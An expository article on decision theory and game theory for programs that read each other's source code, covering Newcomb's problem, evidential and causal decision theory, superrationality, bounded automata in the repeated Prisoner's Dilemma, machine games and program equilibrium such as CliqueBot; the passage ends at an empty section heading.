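# Decision theory for agents that model one another under limited computation: program equilibrium, logical uncertainty and updateless choice

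## Why agents that predict each other need a special theory

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what each option will bring. Game theory studies the same question when the result also depends on other agents' choices. Both were developed for humans, who can only guess at one another's reasoning from the outside. A computer program can be examined more closely because its source code determines what it does with any given input. Another program can search that code, run it or try to prove theorems about it. If both programs can read each other's code, each has to reason about how the other is reasoning about it, and to do so in limited time.

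The usual test case is a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Talking to Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, who works on multi-agent AI safety at Carnegie Mellon University, described it as a choice between raising your own utility by 1 and raising the other player's by 3, where utility is a number for how much a player values an outcome. Subtracting 1 from every payoff leaves the incentives alone and gives this table, with the row player's payoff first:

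| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player gets exactly 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does (3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, 0 instead of −1 if the other defects). Defection therefore dominates cooperation. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Both players would do better under mutual cooperation, which gives them 2 each, but either could then gain by defecting.

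Now suppose that each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". The program may use that input in any way. Oesterheld gives a deliberately pointless example, a program that cooperates if the fifth character of the opponent's code is an "a". Even this program undermines the argument for defection, which compares a player's two options while holding the opponent's action fixed. If the opponent's program reads the player's code, submitting different code can change the opponent's action. Mutual cooperation can then be stable, as a Nash equilibrium between submitted programs (a "program equilibrium").

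It is less clear how often anyone will play such games. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that Nash equilibrium was developed without mutual transparency in mind, and suggest that it may fit AI agents with readable code rather badly. Their other examples are smart contracts and language models whose "program" is a human-written prompt. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, add the case of a company that reads another company's bylaws, and argue that even the outcomes of single games between such readers are counterintuitive and poorly understood. Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the code it uses to allocate donations, but he grants that whoever deploys an AI system can also keep quiet about how it works, in which case none of this applies.

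In a game like this, the person who writes the program can reason about cause and effect in the ordinary way, because the opponent will read the program's text and react to it. Once the program is running, the opponent already has that text, and nothing the program does can change it. If the program chooses its action by weighing its options, it is unclear what rule it should use to weigh them.

### Two rules for weighing an act

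Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks an act A by the utility one should expect on learning that one has performed it:

V(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) · U(A and Sᵢ)

The Sᵢ are the possible states of the world, P(Sᵢ | A) is the probability of a state given the act, and U is the utility of the resulting outcome. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act brings about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives several formulations, of which the philosopher David Lewis's is the shortest:

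EU(A) = Σ P(Kᵢ) · U(Kᵢ and A)

Each Kᵢ is a complete hypothesis about whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present acts. When CDT scores an act A, it weights each hypothesis by its unconditional probability, P(Kᵢ), and so ignores any evidence that A provides about which Kᵢ is true.

The two rules agree for most choices. Nozick (1969) published the case where they disagree in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has prepared two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000. The opaque one holds $1,000,000 if the being predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. The contents are fixed before you choose.

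Suppose the prediction is right 99% of the time, and treat dollars as utility. Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000, so an EDT agent takes one box. For a CDT agent, let q be the probability that the million is there. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000q and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so the agent takes both, whatever q is.

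Critics of causal decision theory (CDT) object that people who take one box end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can also concede that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to take one box before the being makes its prediction, and still hold that the act is a mistake. This concession matters for programs, because writing a program's code is a way of cultivating its disposition. The remaining dispute is over how an agent should choose if nobody prepared it for the case.

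The Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy has the same structure. Both copies run the same code on the same input, so they return the same action. Under EDT, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 0, so the agent cooperates. Under CDT, if the agent assigns probability q to the copy cooperating, cooperating is worth 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 and defecting is worth 3q, so defecting is better by 1 whatever q is. Two CDT agents therefore get 0 each, while two EDT agents get 2 each. A defender of CDT will say, correctly, that each EDT agent would have got 3 by defecting while the other cooperated. Most of the disagreement is about whether that outcome was a real possibility, given that the two agents run identical code.

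Exact copies are rare among people. Oesterheld remarks that it is hard to tell how similar even a brother's reasoning is to one's own, whereas several copies of one computer program are normal. But an EDT agent can cooperate even if the other player is not an exact copy. Let p be the probability that the other player's act matches one's own, whichever act that is. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, and defecting has an expected payoff of 3(1 − p) = 3 − 3p. An EDT agent therefore cooperates when p exceeds 2/3. At p = 0.6 it defects (0.8 for cooperating against 1.2 for defecting), and at p = 0.9 it cooperates (1.7 against 0.3).

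This threshold is a case of a general formula from Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). Lewis argued that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, with each prisoner serving as the predictor of the other. He noted that the best way to predict someone is to put a replica of them in a replica of their situation, and that a fellow prisoner is a replica, though often a poor one. The two rules recommend different choices once the average reliability of the prediction exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the small sure gain divided by the large gain that depends on the other party. In Newcomb's problem, r is 1/1,000, so the threshold is 0.5005. In the table above, defecting always adds 1 and the other player's cooperation always adds 3, so r is 1/3 and the threshold is 2/3. Lewis would have defected at any reliability, on the ground that the other prisoner's act does not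 depend on his.

Neither formula includes a way to calculate p. A person estimates p from resemblance and past behaviour, but a program that has its opponent's source code should be able to determine it more accurately.

### Superrationality

An informal precursor to much of this work is a June 1983 column in *Scientific American*, in which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reported that he had asked twenty friends to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each against the other nineteen, for real money. Each pair earned $3 each if both cooperated and $1 each if both defected; if only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator nothing. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) reprints the column with his argument for cooperating. He argued that if reasoning alone settles the answer, everyone who reasons correctly will reach the same one, just as two schoolchildren working separately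 will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. The only outcomes open to ideal reasoners are therefore universal cooperation, worth $57 to each, and universal defection, worth $19. Hofstadter called players superrational if they reason this way and count on one another to do so.

The argument also holds if players may randomise. In the table above, if both cooperate with the same probability x, each player's expected payoff is 2x² + 3x(1 − x) − x(1 − x) = 2x, which is highest when both are certain to cooperate.

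His friends were not persuaded. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while six cooperated and earned $15 each. One of them, Scott Buresh, used his own mind as a model of the others. He found himself inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, inferred that about a third of the group would cooperate, and, given that forecast, defected. Hofstadter objected that Buresh's model left out this last step, which the others could take too. Martin Gardner, another of the twenty, also defected, complaining of an endless regress in which each player anticipates the other's anticipation.

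Hofstadter thought symmetry cut the regress short, but he also saw that a slight doubt could restart it. In a variant due to his friend Bob Wolf, twenty people can each press a button for a sure $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone presses, those who held back get nothing. Holding back has the higher expected payoff only if each of the other nineteen, deciding independently, holds back with probability above roughly 0.886. Someone who notices a slight hesitation in themselves has reason to suspect it in everybody, which is reason to hesitate more. Further reasoning about one another's reasoning increases the doubt until pressing looks like the only sensible act.

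Hofstadter never published a full theory, as Abram Demski and others note in the entry on superrationality at the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. The principle they draw from his examples is to reason as if you controlled the other player's policy in a symmetric game. That leaves open how to play against an opponent who is only partly like you, and how to establish the likeness. Functional and updateless decision theory (FDT and UDT) are later attempts at a general rule in the same spirit.

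### Simulation that never ends

When a program can read its opponent's source code, the obvious way to predict the opponent is to run that code. The opponent's action depends on its input, which is the program's own source code, so the program needs a copy of its own source code to make the prediction.

Cooper and colleagues assume that every program has a copy of its own source code, which a tournament organiser could supply as an extra input. But a program can also build the copy itself, which is called quining. The programmer writes the program with a gap in it, stores that gapped text inside the program as a string, and adds an instruction to fill the gap with the string in quotation marks. The gap is needed because a program cannot contain a full quotation of itself, which would have to be as long as the whole program. If the details are right, the result is the program's exact source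 code.

The program "run the opponent on my code and copy its action" cooperates with an unconditional cooperator and defects against an unconditional defector. But it never halts against a copy of itself, because the first program simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on without end. In the formal model of Cooper and colleagues, payoffs are undefined for programs that fail to halt against each other.

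Two programs cannot both halt after simulating each other in full, however fast the hardware. Suppose program A simulates program B in full and halts after a steps, and B simulates A in full and halts after b steps. If each simulated step takes at least one real step, and each program needs a few steps of its own, then a is greater than b and b is greater than a, which is impossible.

Cutting the simulation off after a time limit also fails. If the program defects whenever its simulation runs out of time, two copies playing each other will both time out and defect. If it cooperates in that case, an opponent can idle until the cutoff has passed and then defect, for a payoff of 3.

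Another problem has nothing to do with time. If two programs copy each other, "both cooperate" and "both defect" are equally consistent predictions, and the code doesn't determine which is right. If one program copies its opponent and the other does the opposite of what its opponent does, no prediction is consistent, so no forecasting method, however powerful, could give both programs a correct forecast.

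### Beliefs about a known program

Instead of running its opponent, an agent might settle for a probability that the opponent will cooperate, like the p in the earlier calculation. The standard theory of belief makes this difficult. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to possibilities and revises them as evidence arrives. The axioms of probability give every logical truth probability 1 and make whatever follows from a claim at least as probable as the claim. The output of a deterministic program that halts follows from its code and input, so an agent certain of both must assign probability 0 or 1 to the program cooperating.

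Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every consequence of its beliefs. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare such an agent to someone playing a video game that fits entirely inside his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but he knows what every sequence of button presses would produce in any particular game. An agent that is part of the world it reasons about must be smaller than that world, so it cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of it.

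Source code is a slightly special case, because an agent may easily fit its opponent's text in memory, but not all of the text's consequences. Take a program that cooperates if the trillionth binary digit of π is 1. Anyone can understand it in a few seconds, but for an agent with a minute to predict whether it will cooperate, a probability of about one half seems the only reasonable answer. The axioms don't allow an agent that is certain of the code to give that answer.

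Assuming logical omniscience also causes a problem when an agent reasons about its own choice. An agent that knows its own code, and everything that follows from it, already knows which act it will choose. Every other act then has probability 0, and, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, the conditional probability in the EDT formula becomes zero divided by zero for those acts. Logical omniscience also assumes that the agent has finished all its computing before the game begins, but two agents whose computations are about each other cannot each finish before the other.

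### What "limited computation" can mean

Theorists have modelled the missing limit on computation in several ways. One is to subtract a penalty for computation from the payoff, so that a player may prefer a simple program to a clever one. For programs that look for proofs about their opponents, the natural limit is on the length of the proof. Tournament organisers tend to limit running time, and Filan entered a tournament that disqualified any program that ran too long. Logical induction, a way of giving probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted, lets an agent's beliefs start out crude and improve the longer it computes. These limits are not interchangeable. For example, limiting proofs to a few hundred characters does not ensure a short running time, because no existing computer could finish checking every possible proof up to that length.

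## Games in which computation has a price

In the 1980s, economists began adding limits on computation to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same two players play many times. Some capped the complexity of a player's strategy, while others allowed any complexity but reduced a player's payoff for using a more complex strategy. A cap can make cooperation stable, but even a tiny penalty for complexity can destroy it.

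### Machines that cannot count to 100

Suppose two players know they will play exactly 100 rounds with the standard payoffs. Their choices in round 100 cannot affect any later round, so both defect, as they would in a single round. Since both will defect in round 100 whatever happens in round 99, they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. Each player ends with 0, whereas cooperating in every round would have given each of them 200.

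The argument allows players to use any strategy, and most strategies are extremely complicated. A strategy must specify an action after every possible sequence of the opponent's moves, and the survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* gives the number of strategies for n rounds as 2^(2ⁿ − 1). Neyman observes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that for 100 rounds, writing out this number would take more digits than there are letters in all the books in the world.

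Neyman therefore restricts players to finite automata, a very simple model of a computer. A finite automaton is in one of a fixed number of states. Its current state determines its action, and the opponent's action determines its next state. The number of states measures the strategy's complexity. Always defecting takes one state, while tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action, takes two.

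Against tit for tat, each act of cooperation costs a player 1 and, unless it comes in the last round, earns 3 in the next. Tit for tat's own cooperation in round 1 is worth another 3. A player's total over 100 rounds is therefore

3 + 2c − d

where c is the number of times the player cooperates in rounds 1 to 99, and d is 1 if it cooperates in round 100 and 0 if it defects. A second tit-for-tat machine gets 3 + 198 − 1 = 200. The only way to do better is to cooperate 99 times and then defect, for 201. An automaton that does this sees its opponent cooperate in every round, so it has to keep count with its own states. It needs 99 different cooperating states, because returning to an earlier one would put it in a loop, and one more state for the defection. If both players have between 2 and 99 states, neither can improve on tit for tat, and mutual tit for tat is an equilibrium. *Why Philosophers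 Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the general condition: at least two states, and fewer states than rounds.

With 100 states or more, mutual tit for tat is no longer an equilibrium, but longer games can have other cooperative equilibria. Neyman announced the first such result in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and each player has between T^(1/k) and T^k states, some equilibrium gives both players an average payoff within 1/k of the payoff from mutual cooperation. With k = 3 and a million rounds (assuming that a million is enough), the range is 100 to 10¹⁸ states. In 1994, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis extended the result to state limits that grow more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds.

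In their proof, the players use up the memory they would need to count the rounds. The University of Illinois' *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of course slides, outlines the steps. In the opening rounds, each player plays a random string of moves, its "business card". The players then even out any difference in score from the cards and start to cooperate. From time to time, each must play back a combination of the two cards, and any deviation triggers defection for the rest of the game. A player with too few states cannot both remember the cards and count down to the end.

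There is also an upper limit. According to *Computer Science and Game Theory*, if both players have at least 2^(n−1) states in an n-round game, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. For 100 rounds, that means 2⁹⁹ states, or about 6 × 10²⁹. A computer with b bits of memory has 2ᵇ possible states, so 99 bits are enough to reach this limit, and seven bits are enough to count to 100. Any real computer has far more memory than either requires. A cap on memory can therefore explain cooperation between programs only if the game has more rounds than at least one of them has bits of memory. Capping program length leads to a similar condition. *Bounded rationality of restricted Turing machines* reports that Lacôte showed in 2005 that cooperation can survive in a finitely repeated game if and only if the shortest program for one player's strategy is much shorter than the number of rounds.

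Limiting only one player can be enough to sustain cooperation. If one player has between 2 and 98 states and the other has no limit, the limited player can play tit for tat while the other plays tit for tat for 99 rounds and then defects. They get 197 and 201, and neither can gain by switching. But a player that could choose its own limit would want a higher one. Yue and Mengrui call the Papadimitriou–Yannakakis result "fragile" for this reason in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*. Against tit for tat, going from 2 states to 100 raises a player's total from 200 to 201, so mutual tit for tat is stable only if the extra states are unavailable or carry a penalty of at least one point.

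A moderate advantage in memory helps surprisingly little in games of pure prediction. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. If the players are finite automata, one with n states can pick a random sequence of n choices and repeat it forever. The opponent has to find out which of the 2ⁿ sequences it is facing to exploit this. Ben-Porath proved, as Neyman recounts, that the opponent gains almost nothing in the long run if its number of states grows more slowly than exponentially with n. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (2020) puts the size of an automaton that can beat every n-state opponent at roughly 2ⁿ states. These automata see only each other's moves, and a player that could read its opponent's transition table would not have to search for the sequence.

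### Paying for every state

Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the cap with a preference for machines with fewer states. His players repeat the game forever, with the standard payoffs. They care first about their average payoff per round and use the number of states only to break ties. Even this weak preference rules out steady cooperation.

Suppose two machines each cooperate until the other defects, and then defect forever. As long as both cooperate, neither uses its punishing state, so each player can drop that state without losing any payoff and prefers to do so. A machine without that state can only cooperate, so the opponent can exploit it. Mutual tit for tat fails for the same reason.

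Rubinstein looks for pairs of machines that neither player would want to replace at any stage of the game. In every such pair, either both players average 0 or they take turns defecting against a cooperator. The simplest way of taking turns gives both an average of 1, half of what mutual cooperation would give. Each machine has two states. In the first it defects until the opponent cooperates, and in the second it cooperates once and then returns to the first. One machine starts in the first state and the other in the second. If a player refuses to take its turn at cooperating, the opponent's machine keeps defecting. This threat survives because the state that carries it out is also used when both players take their turns.

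This result depends on how computation is charged for. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, prove that if memory is costly and players can use automata that randomise, every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what it can guarantee itself can again arise in equilibrium. In the evolutionary simulations of *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information*, cooperation broke down when machines were penalised for their size, but not when they were penalised for how often they switched states.

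### Machine games

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, replace automata with Turing machines, which can carry out any computation. Each player i chooses a machine, which receives the player's private information tᵢ as input and outputs an action aᵢ. A complexity function assigns a number cᵢ to running that machine on that input. The number can stand for running time, memory or program length, or even for the trouble of finding a new strategy. A player's utility is

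uᵢ(t, a, c)

where t, a and c list the information, actions and complexities of all the players. A player can therefore care about its opponent's complexity too, for instance if all it wants is to finish first. Nash equilibrium keeps its usual meaning, except that players choose machines instead of actions.

In this framework a charge for memory can support cooperation, contrary to what Rubinstein found, because memory is counted differently. Halpern and Pass give each machine the opponent's last move as an input, so tit for tat needs only one state and incurs no charge, while a machine that counts rounds does. They also discount later payoffs by a factor δ per round. With the standard payoffs, defecting in the last of 100 rounds gains only δ¹⁰⁰, which is about 0.006 for δ = 0.95. Any charge above that makes mutual tit for tat an equilibrium. They suggest testing the idea on people by showing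 them how many rounds remain. If their behaviour changes, keeping count may have been a real burden.

None of this helps in a single round, where defection still dominates if "always defect" costs no more to run than "always cooperate".

The primality example has only one player, who receives a random odd number between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹ and can declare it prime or composite, or decline to answer. A correct answer is worth 2, a wrong one −1,000, and declining 1. Printing a fixed answer doesn't reduce the payoff, but testing the number takes long enough to reduce it by 2. Without that reduction, the player would test the number and get 2. With it, testing yields 0. About one in 35 odd numbers of this size is prime, so always answering "composite" yields about −27 on average. The best machine therefore always declines, which yields 1.

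Suppose the number is prime. The best machine for that number prints "prime" without calculating anything, and yields 2. Machine games lack a property of ordinary games with private information, in which a strategy that is best on average is also best for each piece of information the player might receive. A player who doesn't know that the number is prime has no reason to choose that machine, and Halpern and Pass acknowledge that calling it the best response assumes the player does know.

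### Rock-paper-scissors without an equilibrium

Every ordinary game with finitely many players and actions has a Nash equilibrium, provided the players can randomise. In rock-paper-scissors the only one is for both players to choose each action with probability 1/3. Halpern and Pass assign complexity 1 to machines that always play the same action and complexity 2 to machines that randomise. They subtract the complexity of each player's machine from that player's payoff, which is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie.

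A random mixture earns the average of what its actions would earn, so some fixed action always does at least as well. The fixed action also carries a charge 1 lower, so a machine that randomises is never a best response. Any equilibrium must therefore consist of two fixed actions. But then at least one player is not winning and could win by switching, so the game has no Nash equilibrium. The same argument works for any extra charge on randomising, however small.

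A game can lose its equilibrium even without a direct charge for randomising. Suppose the first 10,000 steps of computation are free, each later step lowers the player's payoff, and machines randomise by tossing a fair coin. T tosses have 2ᵀ equally likely results, so a machine that always stops within T tosses plays each action with probability m/2ᵀ for some whole number m, which is never exactly 1/3. A machine can achieve exactly 1/3 by tossing twice, assigning an action to each of three results and starting again on the fourth, but it may then run past the free steps. Playing a fixed action uses only free steps, so again there is no equilibrium.

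How much this matters in practice depends on how far computation reduces the payoffs. In the coin version, both players can stop when the free steps run out and play rock if they still have no result. Neither could then gain more than a minute amount by switching strategies, which is close enough to an equilibrium for most purposes. In the version with complexities 1 and 2, if both players randomise evenly, either could gain a full point, the difference between a win and a tie, by switching to a fixed action.

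An equilibrium is guaranteed to exist under either of two sets of conditions. Halpern and Pass prove that if complexity has no effect on utility, an equilibrium exists as long as the game has finitely many possible inputs, a bound on the length of outputs, and computable probabilities and payoffs. Some games have equilibria only with irrational probabilities, so the proof has to show that a machine can produce suitable ones. If complexity does affect utility, an equilibrium exists as long as there are finitely many inputs and players can randomise over a finite set of deterministic machines, losing utility only for the machine they end up running and not for the randomising. The machines then serve as the actions of an ordinary finite game. In rock-paper-scissors, this makes the even mixture an equilibrium again, with each player losing 1 unit of utility.

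A player may not need true randomness if its opponent's computation is limited. A pseudorandom generator expands a short random seed into a long sequence whose next digit no program below a certain size and running time can guess much better than chance. The existence of such generators is a standard assumption in cryptography. In a model of tennis that Halpern and Pass construct, the server uses one to choose sides. The seed fixes every serve in advance, but the receiver doesn't try to predict the serves because the computation would lower its payoff by more than correct predictions would raise it.

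### What the players must already know

Charging for computation explains some things that standard theory cannot. Halpern and Pass describe a secret worth $1,000,000, locked in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits. The standard measure of the value of information assigns no value to the first 20 digits, because they do not change the probability of any candidate for the secret. But they reduce the search from about a trillion combinations to about a million, so a player charged for each attempt should be willing to pay for them.

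However, a modeller who is free to set the penalties for computation can explain almost anything. Halpern and Pass concede that suitable penalties can make any computable set of strategies an equilibrium. They reply that people do stick with strategies they know to be inferior, because switching takes effort. That is plausible, but the theory is then informative only where someone can measure the penalties independently.

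A more basic problem is that the players must already know what every machine does. Halpern and Pass assume that players know each machine's costs, and they assign no cost to working out which machine is best. Rubinstein also leaves out this cost. The assumption suits players with long experience of a fixed set of machines, but not a program that encounters unfamiliar code. Their machines also never receive one another's code. If they did, a machine's output and running time would depend on its opponent, and the modeller would need to know the result for every pair of programs.

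Halpern and Pass represent a player who is unsure whether a number is prime by introducing two possible states of nature, one where the number is prime and one where it is composite, and giving the player a probability for each. As they point out, one of these states is logically impossible, since the number is in fact one or the other. The modeller has to supply the probabilities, and the framework doesn't determine whether a value such as 1/35 is reasonable or how it should change when the player is halfway through a primality test.

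The difficulty remains even if a player's utility also reflects the computation used to make estimates. Estimating the probability that a machine will halt within 10,000 steps takes computation, and a player who has not yet done it may have no probability to put into an expected-utility formula. Halpern and Pass say it is then unclear what would count as an optimal decision. They sketch a model in which each player starts with a few machines it understands. One of these "thinks" by producing more machines or better estimates, and the player stops when it believes it has good enough options. To decide when to stop, though, the player needs some idea of what further thinking would produce, and forming that idea takes computation it has not yet done.

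## Programs that compare each other's code

The simplest way for a program to use its opponent's code is to check whether that code matches its own. This check requires no simulation or prediction, so it avoids the endless regress. It is also enough to make cooperation stable in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The program game

Take any ordinary game as the base game. In the program game built on it, each player submits a program, which receives the other players' source code and outputs an action, or a probability for each action. If two players submit p₁ and p₂, player 1's payoff is

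U₁(p₁, p₂) = u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁))

where p₁(p₂) is the output of p₁ when it receives the code of p₂, and u₁ is player 1's payoff in the base game. The pair is a program equilibrium if neither player can raise their own payoff by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same. This definition comes from Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*. The formula contains p₁ twice because the opponent's program reads it too.

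The formula has no value if a program runs forever. Tennenholtz avoids this by allowing only programs without loops, which always halt, and by heavily penalising any player who submits an invalid program. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, suggests treating a program that never halts as if it had defected. No general method can tell whether a program will ever halt, so a tournament organiser who adopted this rule would in practice need a time limit. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* allows more general programs but reduces a player's payoff the longer its program computes. Cooper and colleagues compare a program only with alternatives that halt. Any of these rules works for programs that only compare texts, because comparing finite texts always finishes.

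### Four discoveries of one program

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, started from an argument that the game theorist Anatol Rapoport had made in 1966 and that closely resembles Hofstadter's. To avoid disputes about free will and backwards causation, Howard replaced the players with programs. He took up the economist Ken Binmore's suggestion to study players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode their entire programs) written on their foreheads. Howard's program, which he called MIRROR, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Later authors call it CliqueBot.

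Howard imagined a tournament in which five copies of CliqueBot and five unconditional defectors all play one another once. With the standard payoffs, each defector scores 0 and each CliqueBot scores 8, earning 2 points against each of the other four copies. Howard used slightly different payoffs, which gave scores of 9 and 13 respectively. To show that a program can recognise itself, he published a 37-line BASIC program that stores a copy of its own instructions as data, much as in quining.

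Just before his paper went to print, Howard learned that the economist R. Preston McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished article of 1984. Rubinstein presented the program again in his book *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998), and Tennenholtz did so in 2004. Tennenholtz was inspired by John von Neumann's 1945 explanation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read. In *Program equilibrium* (2013), van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge credit Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it, although McAfee preceded both.

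To see why two CliqueBots are in equilibrium, suppose player 2 submits CliqueBot and consider everything player 1 could do:

| Player 1's program | CliqueBot's action | Player 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to CliqueBot, so it cooperates | Cooperate | 2 |
| Any other text, and it cooperates | Defect | −1 |
| Any other text, and it defects | Defect | 0 |

If player 2 submits CliqueBot, player 1 gets 2 by submitting it too and at most 0 by submitting any other program. The same holds with the players reversed, so neither has a reason to switch. To get 3, player 1 would need a program that defects while CliqueBot cooperates with it, but CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which also cooperate. For the same reason, CliqueBot never gets −1, whatever program it faces.

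Mutual defection remains an equilibrium. If one player submits a program that defects regardless of the other program's code, the other player can do no better than defect.

Howard considered the objection that two players with the same program are one individual, and so are not playing a proper game. He replied that a more sophisticated program could compare only the subroutine that each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two programs that differ in every other respect could then cooperate. He also noted that one can write two different programs that each recognise the other but not themselves. Cooperation depends on each program passing the other's test, and using identical programs is the simplest way to arrange this.

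### Almost any outcome can be stable

Tennenholtz extended the idea from the Prisoner's Dilemma to games in general. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold them, if the player makes the best possible response. With the standard payoffs it is 0, because a player whose opponent defects can still get 0 by defecting. His theorem states that a combination of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if

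- the players could obtain it in the base game by randomising independently of one another, and
- it gives each player at least their minimax value.

Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems, after an older result about repeated games.

The proof uses a longer version of CliqueBot. All the players submit the same text. For each player, it lists a strategy to follow and the strategies with which the others can hold that player to their minimax value. If another player's text differs from its own, the program punishes that player. Otherwise it looks up its own player's number and follows the strategy listed for that number. Nobody gains by submitting a different text, because the punishment leaves them with at most their minimax value.

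Suppose, for example, that the text tells player 1 always to cooperate and player 2 to cooperate with probability q. With the standard payoffs, player 1 gets 2 with probability q and −1 otherwise, for an average of

2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1

Player 2 gets 2q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − q. Player 1 could instead submit a program that always defects, which guarantees at least 0. The arrangement is therefore sustainable only if player 1's payoff, 3q − 1, is at least 0, so q must be at least 1/3. At q = 1/3, player 1 gets 0, the same as from mutual defection, while player 2 gets about 2.67. Player 2 cannot gain by defecting more often, because that would require a different program text, and player 1's program would then defect.

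The theorem thus permits very unequal outcomes, as well as the equal outcome at q = 1, everything in between, the reverse arrangements that favour player 1, and mutual defection. It gives no reason to expect one of these rather than another. Ruling out wasteful outcomes does little to narrow the set, because for any q from 1/3 to 1, no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Players who cannot talk beforehand have to choose among these equilibria on some other basis, and each would like to be the one who defects part of the time.

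### Conditional commitments

Because Tennenholtz's players randomise independently, his theorem leaves out some fair bargains. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which two players can each fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both relinquish, both get 0. The players could toss a coin to decide who fights, which would give each 5 on average. But if each independently fights with probability f, each gets 10f − 8f² on average, which is at most 3.125.

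Kalai and colleagues work with "commitment devices" instead of programs. A device determines a player's action for each device the opponent might choose. It could be a contract, a newspaper advertisement or a lawyer known to be tough. The model avoids circularity because a device responds to the opponent's device, not to the opponent's eventual action. If two shops each promise to undercut the other's selling price by $50, no pair of prices is consistent with both promises. If each shop instead prints a price in its advertisement and a rule for responding to the other's printed price, the selling prices are well defined.

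Their theorem covers every two-player game with finitely many actions. For each game, they construct a single set of devices that lets the players reach, in equilibrium, any pair of average payoffs that gives each at least their minimax value, including pairs that require a shared coin toss. Commitment is also voluntary, since a player can always play an action of the base game unconditionally, without revealing it to the opponent's device.

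The players can toss the coin themselves, without a referee. Each player's device contains a proposal for how to play, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two proposals match, the devices add the two numbers and discard the whole-number part of the sum. As long as one player picks their number at random, the result is random too, and the other player cannot influence it. In the example, player 1 might fight if the result is below 1/2, and player 2 otherwise. If the proposals differ, both devices play their fallback actions, which each player chooses so as to hold the other to the minimax value.

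This still requires the two players to make the same proposal. Kalai and colleagues compare them to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with an enormous supply of contracts, where a contract takes effect only if both sign it. They think the two will probably choose the same contract if they can talk first, but find it hard to imagine them doing so without talking.

### One extra space

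CliqueBot requires even closer agreement, because the players must write the same program character for character. If one player's version contains an extra space, both programs defect and each player gets 0 instead of 2. Howard saw this problem in 1988. He expected it to produce a population of many types that differ only very slightly, yet cooperate within their own type and defect against the others.

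The definition of program equilibrium doesn't capture this weakness. It requires only that, for a given pair of programs, neither player could gain by switching alone. It doesn't cover how two people who write their programs separately would arrive at that pair.

Part of the problem is easy to fix. A program could delete spaces and comments before it compares the texts, or compare only the relevant subroutine, as Howard proposed. But in the conversation with Filan, Oesterheld gave an example that these fixes would not solve. One person writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and another writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two rules look equivalent, yet the programs defect against each other.

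No general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so programs cannot always compare behavior instead of code. Even a perfect method would not help here because, as Filan pointed out, Oesterheld's two programs behave differently. Each cooperates only with its own text, so if both receive the first program's text, the first cooperates and the second defects.

A looser test is also risky because a program that defects might pass it. Howard described the problem as how to cooperate with more kinds of opponents without becoming exploitable. Later authors have tried to solve it with programs that simulate their opponents or search for proofs about them. Oesterheld notes that CliqueBot defects against all of these programs too.

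### Cooperating with similar opponents

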